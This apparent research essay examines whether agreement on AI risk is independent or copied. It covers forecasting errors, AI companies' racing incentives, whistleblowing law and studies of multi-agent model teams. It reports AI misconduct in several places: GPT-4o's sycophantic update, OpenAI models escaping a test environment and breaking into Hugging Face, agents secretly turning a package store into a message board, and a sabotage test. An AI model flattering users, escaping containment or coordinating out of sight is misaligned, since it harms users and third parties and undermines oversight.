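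The follow-up can't show how either side formed its original view. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and they found the concerned participants through the network whose independence is in question: staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community that also funds much of AI safety. Stubbornness is not unique to disputes about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other disputes. When asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

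### Mistakes that both camps made

People who disagree about the danger of AI can still err in the same direction about its progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%, to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

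Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have helped much. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and specialists gave it 8.6%, so a mixed panel that averaged them would have said about 5.5%. The four surprises also amount to fewer than four independent errors, because a person who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all of them.

The specialists predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, but both camps expected too much progress in green technology, so the specialists were further off there. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two camps were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear connection with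 how worried a person was about extinction. The scores are therefore not yet a reason to believe one camp over the other about 2100.

The writer Benjamin Todd found a similar pattern in more recent forecasts when he scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it, as had Todd himself. In March 2025 he had argued there was a significant chance of AI with general human abilities by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company leaders' hype.

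Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This counts against ignoring their forecasts because they had products to sell. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a forecast, not proof that it is wrong. But even if company leaders are right about the speed of progress, they may be wrong about its dangers.

None of this shows that forecasters copied one another. Many may have independently assumed that the next few years would look like the last few. That was a good assumption on most of the tournament's questions, where individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The median of many forecasts was also more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This is some evidence of independence, because taking the median could not have helped if everyone had made identical errors. On AI, however,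 their errors tended to fall in the same direction.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

A field can also lose independence when its researchers don't talk to those in neighbouring fields. AI safety researchers have mostly worried about catastrophe, while AI ethics researchers have focused on present harms such as racism, sexism and the concentration of power. Two of McLean's interviewees said safety researchers had dismissed the ethicists too quickly, on the grounds that extinction matters infinitely more. Meanwhile, Alexander notes that some critics say companies talk about extinction to distract people from harms like plagiarism and water use.

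Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told McLean that the two groups often want the same things, including independent audits and more testing before release. He thinks stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of whether anyone can control what it does. Ngo considers the same kind of work a corruption of alignment research, because he thinks companies used the word "harmless" to impose political opinions. So even people who worry about catastrophe disagree about the common ground.

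The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield gave McLean an example of the problems the separation may cause. Technical researchers often assume that everyone could agree on a list of human values, and that the problem is getting an AI system to follow it. Social scientists tend to think that norms emerge from people's interactions and keep changing. Signs telling people to wear masks stayed up after the pandemic, but most people understood that they no longer applied. A safety team with no social scientist may never ask whether its AI system could recognize that a posted rule no longer applies.

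McLean interviewed only people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so these are mainly one side's opinions of the split. Counting how often the two groups cite each other or write papers together would measure the split better, though a low count wouldn't always indicate a problem. A researcher who studies bias in hiring software may have little reason to cite a paper on scheming. But if researchers from both groups write about auditing AI companies and never cite each other, they are probably missing something useful.

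### Herding and bystanders

Psychological research gives some reasons to expect people in AI safety to copy one another's views, but few direct tests. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, reviewed research on human biases and asked how each might affect people who build, study or regulate AI. They suggest that people may adopt whatever view of AI prevails among their peers, whether alarm or indifference. Most of the evidence they cite comes from outside AI. A meta-analysis found that "likes" and similar signs of popularity made social media posts seem slightly more credible, and people choosing retirement plans or disability insurance were more likely to pick an option when a larger share of their peers had picked it.

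They also discuss the bystander effect, in which a person who sees smoke coming into a room is less likely to act if others are there. One cause is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person sees that nobody else looks alarmed and takes this as a sign that nothing is wrong. Another is that each person thinks somebody else will deal with it.

Roy-Stang and Davies propose tests of these ideas but did not run them. One is a survey that would ask people whether they see a high risk of catastrophe from AI, whether they think others are acting on it, and whether they are doing anything themselves. They predict that among worried people, those who think nobody else is acting will do the least, which would fit pluralistic ignorance. If people were mainly leaving the job to others, those who think others are acting should do the least. The survey could help separate the two causes, although people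 who do nothing may also excuse themselves by saying that nobody else is acting.

In the Persuasion Tournament, Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly worried about AI thought other participants' long-range forecasts were higher than they were. In an Abilene Paradox, they would have underestimated those forecasts and kept their own worries quiet. This is evidence against the idea that worried people generally feel alone, at least in a tournament that rewarded them for speaking. A junior employee at an AI company may be in a very different position.

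### Telling copied agreement from independent agreement

Resolved forecasts can show how much a crowd's agreement is worth. Suppose everybody's errors are about the same size and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of n people's forecasts is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

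effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | 1,580 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between people's errors would reduce a survey as large as the one by Grace and colleagues to about 20 independent opinions. At 0.30, asking 1,580 people is hardly better than asking ten. Nobody can calculate this correlation for forecasts of extinction, but researchers could estimate it from short-range questions about AI, though they would need many more than the four AI results the tournament has produced. They could then check whether errors are more alike among people who share a funder, an employer or a favourite author. If they aren't, the complaint about insularity is much weaker.

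A high correlation still would not prove copying, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes. The timing of changes in their estimates would help distinguish the two explanations. If forecasters who do not know one another all raise their estimates in the week after a worrying test result, they are probably responding to the result. But if a prominent researcher changes her mind in March and, with no new evidence, her collaborators follow in April and their readers in May, her change of mind probably influenced theirs. To detect these patterns, someone would have to regularly record each person's forecast, their reasons for any change and what they had recently read. It would also help to record the views of people who leave the field or lose their funding, since a belief that fades soon after the income stops may have depended on it.

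An experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could ask forecasters for a private estimate, then tell one randomly chosen group only that several respected colleagues had raised theirs. A second group would read the evidence that persuaded those colleagues, without learning who they were or what they concluded, and a third would get neither. If learning that colleagues had raised their estimates changed forecasters' own about as much as reading the evidence did, forecasters would have good reason to discount much of the agreement they see around them. If only the evidence had a large effect, the field's agreement would deserve more trust than its critics give it.

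## Do AI companies press on because of misread colleagues, fear or competition?

In 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, and several of the companies' leaders, said that the industry needed a way to slow down, but the companies kept training stronger models. This looks a little like the drive to Abilene, which Harvey's family made because each of them misread what the others wanted. But people also carry on with something they dislike because they would lose money or a career by objecting, or because a rival would profit if they stopped. The difference matters because a frank conversation can correct a misreading but can't remove the pressure of competition.

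### Who decides

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a group of senior safety staff reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release a model. A board committee oversees them and can delay a launch. When OpenAI made that committee independent in September 2024, its members were a professor of machine learning, a technology executive, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and a former general counsel of Sony. Anthropic's October 2024 policy left the decision to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a "responsible scaling officer". Amodei started out as a biologist, and the officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, as a physicist.

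On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that would make such arrangements more uniform. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These layers are mostly for establishing whether the controls work, and executives still decide whether to train the next model.

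### A model that felt slightly off

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

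OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before it launched the update. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experienced model designers who had talked to it reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI considered holding the update back over the designers' unease, but released it because users had responded well.

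This was not an Abilene Paradox, because the testers voiced their doubts, the decision-makers heard them, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the decision-makers privately opposed the launch. Competition may have made the company impatient, but OpenAI mentions neither a rival nor a deadline. The case most closely matches research on unshared information, which finds that groups give little weight to a fact that only one or two members can vouch for. The testers also couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and some worried more about tone and style than about flattery. Like the engineers before the Challenger launch, they had a concern but lacked the data to prove it.

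The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials with users relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in them.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw of this kind, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates but only 20% of sound ones. Their unease should raise the chance of a flaw from 10% to 25%. If users enjoy flattery, a good trial is no evidence against this flaw, so the chance stays at 25%. But someone who assumes that a good trial is four times as likely for a sound update as for a flawed one will put the chance at about 8%, and will probably launch the update.

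OpenAI also found that several changes had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately, but together they seem to have weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So even a team that listened well to its testers could have missed the cause, because no test covered the combination.

The review is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, published a week after the event. It does not name the people who decided, and "slightly off" may understate what the testers said. But the remedy addresses the mistake the review describes. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. Testers would then no longer have to prove that something was wrong to delay a launch.

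### When silence had a price

Harvey thought people exaggerate what will happen to them if they speak up, but OpenAI put the consequences in writing. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left that year, which Alexander notes could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

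In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter entitled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names. They accused AI companies of stifling criticism, and the headline of The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* captures their main legal point. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to make four commitments:

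- They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body.
- They would support a culture of open criticism.
- They would not punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Fear explains this silence better than misreading does, since a person can know what her colleagues think and still not want to lose $2 million. But silence that a company has paid for can also cause misreading. Suppose half the people who leave a company are worried about its safety, and a worried person who is free to talk does so 60% of the time. When somebody leaves quietly, the chance that she was worried is about 29%. If everyone who leaves has signed a promise to keep quiet, the chance is still 50%. Colleagues who don't know about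 the promise will still assume 29%, so those who are worried will think they are more alone than they are.

Staff now seem readier to speak. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, according to Alexander. Matthew Petti recounts in Reason that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and had not resigned, then publicly agreed that AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. His openness suggests that Anthropic's staff don't stay out of fear, though it is weak evidence about less senior people or other companies.

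### Executives who heard the warning

In another case at OpenAI, employees did speak up, but it made no difference. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees warned executives about weak security around new models. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

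A Chinese summary of the investigation, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that the employees had complained about poor monitoring during tests and saw no extra safeguards follow. Staff said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made most day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every such report seriously and has slowed some of its research. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022.

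Encouraging people to speak up would not have helped here, because they already had. The executives preferred to keep to the schedule. That suggests competition, since a schedule matters most when another company might release its product first, but executives without rivals may also dislike delays.

### Three races that look the same from outside

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to slow down or keep racing. Both face the same choice, so each case needs only one set of numbers. A higher number means a better outcome by the company's own standards.

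If the industry is on a trip to Abilene, each company would rather slow down whatever its rival does:

| Abilene trip | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 4 | 2 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

Slowing is always better than racing by 1, so a company needs some other reason to race. Perhaps its leaders think that investors, staff and the government all want speed and would punish a company that slowed, reducing its payoff by 2. Slowing then seems to be worth 2 or 0, and racing looks better whatever the other company does. If both companies make this mistake, each ends up with 1 when it could have had 4. Once everybody's real wishes are public, the leaders no longer expect to be punished, and both companies slow down.

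In an assurance game, a company wants to slow down only if its rival does too:

| Assurance game | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is the better choice when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), that is, when p is above two thirds. Publishing everyone's wishes raises p, because each company learns that the other would also like to slow down, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose there are four rivals, and any one of them can spoil the arrangement by racing. A company that gives each rival a 90% chance of slowing puts the chance that all four will slow at only 66% (0.9^4), just below two thirds, so it keeps racing.

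In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 1 |

Both companies would prefer 3 each to 1 each, and both may sincerely say so. But saying so publicly doesn't change their incentives, because racing still earns a company 1 more whatever the other does. The payoffs have to change, for example through a law that imposes a penalty larger than 1 for racing. Repetition can also help. If the companies face this choice repeatedly, and each slows only as long as the other does, racing brings 4 once and then 1 in every later round, while slowing brings 3 every time. Slowing is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three. This requires that companies can see what their rivals are doing, and it fails if the winner of one round might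 get so far ahead that there is no next round.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma because any company that slows alone risks defeat. But slowing alone is worth 0 in the assurance game too. The industry is in a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would still race when it was certain that its rivals had slowed.

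Whether a company would slow down along with its rival may depend on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. Suppose slowing together is worth 3 to the company, while racing alone is worth 4 if nothing goes wrong and −6 if it ends in disaster. With a 5% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 3.5 on average, so the company would still rather race. At 15% it is worth only 2.5, so the company would rather slow along with its rival, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if the rival races anyway, the danger exists whatever the company does, and racing remains the better reply. Leaders who are terrified of AI can therefore consistently choose to build it as fast as they can if they expect their rival to race.

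### What happened when people said what they wanted

Events in 2026 provided a rough version of the test, because many people in the industry made their wishes public within a few months. On July 28, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow on its own.

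According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the open letter's signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. One reader's count suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

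It's hard to infer what the employees who didn't sign wanted. They may have disagreed, not known about the letter or preferred to stay out of it. Signing also took less courage than it had in 2024. An ambitious employee may feel some pressure to sign when the chief executive has, as Amodei had, which could explain part of Anthropic's higher share. But Robert O'Callahan, who signed, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere.

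Their bosses followed on September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m.

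Four rivals agreeing in nine hours looks like the end of a trip to Abilene, when one person finally speaks and the others admit they feel the same. There does seem to have been some misreading, since the blogger took the July letter as evidence that support was stronger than he had thought. But the leaders had also just seen new evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Even if nobody had misread their colleagues, a higher estimate of the danger could have turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

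The companies' next actions are more informative. If misreading had been the main obstacle, they should have slowed down soon after September 12. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) could find no new laws and no real enforcement by early December, while models kept getting more powerful. Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced a long list of products designed to make AI more capable and independent. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no legal force.

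The companies did take some steps alone. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposes legislation that would let the government block dangerous training and would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would try a 14-day waiting period.

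Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He expected the waiting period to have a larger effect. Anthropic's 14 days, if it kept to them throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants to make law would delay it by about two months.

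So Anthropic does a little alone and asks the government to impose much more on everyone. If this were an Abilene trip, Anthropic would have no reason to wait for the others. The pattern fits an assurance game among companies that don't yet trust one another and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since in both a company gains from a rule that also binds its rivals. Outside evaluators may eventually help distinguish the two. If companies still race once evaluators can verify that every rival has slowed down when it says it has, they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

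There are hints that companies overestimate at least one of the penalties for slowing down. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the six-week delay. Investors may have admired the caution or thought the delay too short to matter.

### Why an agreement is hard to make

Even companies that trust one another might not be free to agree, because American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back what they sell. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement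 on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can invite evaluators in without asking anyone, but a promise to train more slowly if a rival does the same is the kind of deal that worries lawyers.

American AI companies also face competition from China, which none of them can bind to an agreement. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it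 is serious. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree openly about what to do, so discovering a hidden agreement would not settle the matter.

### Are the leaders only protecting themselves?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has a simpler explanation for the calls to slow down. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's largest companies shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Testing and auditing cost roughly the same however much a company sells. If they cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million.

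Sacks is right about fixed costs, but lawmakers can exempt companies below a certain size or models below a certain amount of computing power. The drawback is that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A rule that delays all companies equally keeps the leader in front, which gives Amodei a motive for asking. That motive doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, agreed with him so quickly.

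In September Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, everyone would know that their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture. Refusal would be a sign of insincerity in an Abilene trip, where a sincere company has no reason to race, but not in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, where even a sincere company would refuse.

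The leaders' appeals for a slowdown are weak evidence of whether they sincerely want one. A company that intends to race still does better if its rival slows down, with a payoff of 4 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 instead of 2 in the assurance game, so an insincere leader would make the same appeal. What leaders said before they had anything to sell, and what they have given up since, is more useful evidence.

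Alexander quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an ordinary employee at OpenAI, was already worrying about how to get competing organisations to cooperate on safety. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to executives that OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of laboratories. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. This is one participant's memory of a bitter dispute, but if it is accurate, OpenAI's leaders openly disagreed about racing in 2017, and nobody was hiding a shared wish to slow down. By November 2026 Brockman had joined Altman in calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

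How much the leaders have given up is harder to judge. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, saying the company had to be able to make confident decisions about safety, but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay and sold its shares as planned. Both sacrifices are small compared with what Coxon or Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Most of the leaders are probably sincerely worried and also prefer solutions that suit their companies. An outsider can therefore take the warnings seriously and still check who benefits from each proposed rule.

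### What the law protects

The signatories of the 2024 letter got part of what they wanted when California passed Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act took effect in January 2026. It bars companies that train the largest AI models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

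Companies with revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously, update them every month on the report's status, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation and wins can recover legal fees.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The protection also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, so it doesn't cover going to a newspaper. An agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company in public, as OpenAI's did, could therefore still keep some concerns from reaching the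 public.

Congress might widen this protection or remove it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, while other proposals would override state AI laws. Amodei argues that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

Senate Bill 53 would not have helped the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off, because flattery is far from catastrophic and nobody is known to have threatened them. It might have helped the two employees who warned about OpenAI's security. An anonymous report through the channel the law requires would have reached the directors within three months, instead of stopping with executives who had models to release. But the directors would still have been free to make the same choice as the executives, and they would have faced the same competitors.

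## Do AI systems on a team correct these failures or repeat them?

AI companies give a growing share of their research, including safety research, to AI agents, so some of the teams that judge AI risk consist partly or wholly of models. Such teams can also form without anyone planning them. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, they turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and that one agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

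Stasser and Titus's students had little to fear from speaking up, but they still chose the wrong candidate. A model could fail in the same way, even though it has no job or friendships to lose.

### Averaging away the expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tested whether teams of four models could do as well as their best member. The models first answered alone, then shared their answers and talked for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each then answered again, and the majority's answer became the team's.

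Some of the tasks came from research on human teams. In one, the models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it NASA's reasoning about each item, and measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. The expert alone had an average error of about 15, while its team's was about 25. Telling the team which member was the expert made no difference. Teams in which all four models had NASA's reasoning had an error of only about 16, so discussion in itself was not the problem.

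The researchers also gave teams 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks, on which different models were best at different questions. They measured the loss as:

relative gap = (best − team) ÷ best

Here "best" means the score a team would get if it answered correctly whenever at least one member had the right answer. The losses ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Team | Team told who knows most | Best single model | Perfect choice of member |
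|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

The 41.1% loss is on Humanity's Last Exam, where the team scored 28% and the perfect judge 47.5%. The team was only one point behind its best single model on that benchmark, and it came within two points of that model on four of the five benchmarks. The large losses therefore mostly reflect how high a standard the perfect judge is.

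The researchers split the loss into two parts, failing to identify the expert and failing to follow a known one, and concluded that the second was the main problem. That is clearly true of the Moon task, but the benchmark results are more mixed. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling teams who the expert was recovered more than half of the loss. Teams given this information also beat the best single model on four benchmarks. A release panel would not have this advantage, because nobody could tell it who knows most about each question.

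Transcripts show how the teams wasted expertise. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to rank a portable heater higher because the landing site was in sunlight and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another model called these points valid but still proposed moving the heater up as a compromise. In two of the three tasks taken from human research, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert, and teams that deferred more to the expert did better.

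Compromise also explains why larger teams did worse. Suppose the expert places an item correctly and everyone else puts it six places too low. If all opinions count equally, the average is 3 places off in a team of two, 4.5 in a team of four and 5.25 in a team of eight. Averaging also limits the damage a saboteur can do. If three members are right and a fourth is six places off, the average is 1.5 places off. When the researchers gave one model the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results were barely worse.

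The researchers suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they did not test this. The models they used are now old. The Moon teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and the newest models on the benchmarks were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Does talking add anything to voting?

Some developers have several copies of a model debate a question before voting on the answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with voting straight away. Across seven sets of questions, one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 72.1%. Five copies averaged 73.8% when they voted after a short debate and 76.9% when they voted without one. The three methods ranked in the same order for a second small model.

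They also explain this mathematically. Suppose a model assigns the right answer a 60% probability and slightly raises the probability of any answer it receives from another model. If the other models are copies with the same probabilities, about 60% of the answers it receives will be right, so on average its probability stays at 60%. Debate changes individual models' probabilities but does not, on average, bring them closer to the truth. The proof assumes that models count each other's answers without evaluating the reasons behind them. It therefore leaves out the main way Laughlin's code-breakers gained from talking, which was that one person showed the others a solution they could check.

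Comparing a team of AI systems with a single answer from one model can make the team look better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat such a single answer. In 53 of them, the team had no advantage over a model that had also answered several times. He also proves that if every agent starts with the same information, talking cannot give them more, although it may help them think longer about what they have.

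A team's results also depend on how it combines its answers. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a blend of several models' answers was worse than a single model's answer over 80% of the time, and that picking the best answer worked better.

Pappu and several other researchers from the expertise study later tried teaching teams how to work together. Their experiment is the closest thing to a rerun of that study. One member read transcripts of the team's earlier attempts and proposed new roles and stages of discussion. The team tested these on practice problems and kept up to ten strategies. For each new problem, it tried each of these, and one member picked the final answer.

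Pappu and colleagues found that the team averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. Its strongest member averaged 48.8% alone, and 58.7% when given about as much computing power as the team. The team also beat the 59.0% that a perfect judge would have scored by choosing among the members' separate answers. On one problem that all three models had got wrong alone, one supplied the main idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the reasoning.

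A second team, working on science knowledge and logic, found the right answer at some point on 87.9% of problems but chose it as its final answer on only 72.8%. Across all eight benchmarks, teams gained most over their strongest member where it was easiest to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. This is Laughlin's condition, which a release decision often fails to meet. Pappu and colleagues used older models because newer ones score too highly on several of these tests, so the study does not show how much current models would gain.

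### Hidden profiles for language models

Copies of one model that read the same question have little new information to share. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave agents different facts in 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents must choose where people should take refuge. All four are told that West City has well-supplied hotels and a bridge leading to it. Only one is told that the river is almost touching the bridge, and only another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. An agent has to combine these two facts to see that the bridge is about to flood.

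Teams drawn from 15 models chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. After discussion, human groups were right 38.5% of the time, compared with 23.3% for teams of GPT-4.1 agents. GPT-4.1 did better than people when both had all the facts, so its teams fell behind because they were worse at getting the facts into the discussion. Larger teams had more trouble sharing facts. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one with seven.

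When the researchers attached everything each agent knew to its first message, GPT-4.1's success rate on a sample of tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's human participants mostly failed even with every fact in front of them. The comparison is weak evidence that models have an advantage, because GPT-4.1 had written most of the tasks and the researchers had kept only those it could usually solve with all the facts. A release panel can't assume that a model given all the facts would solve its problem.

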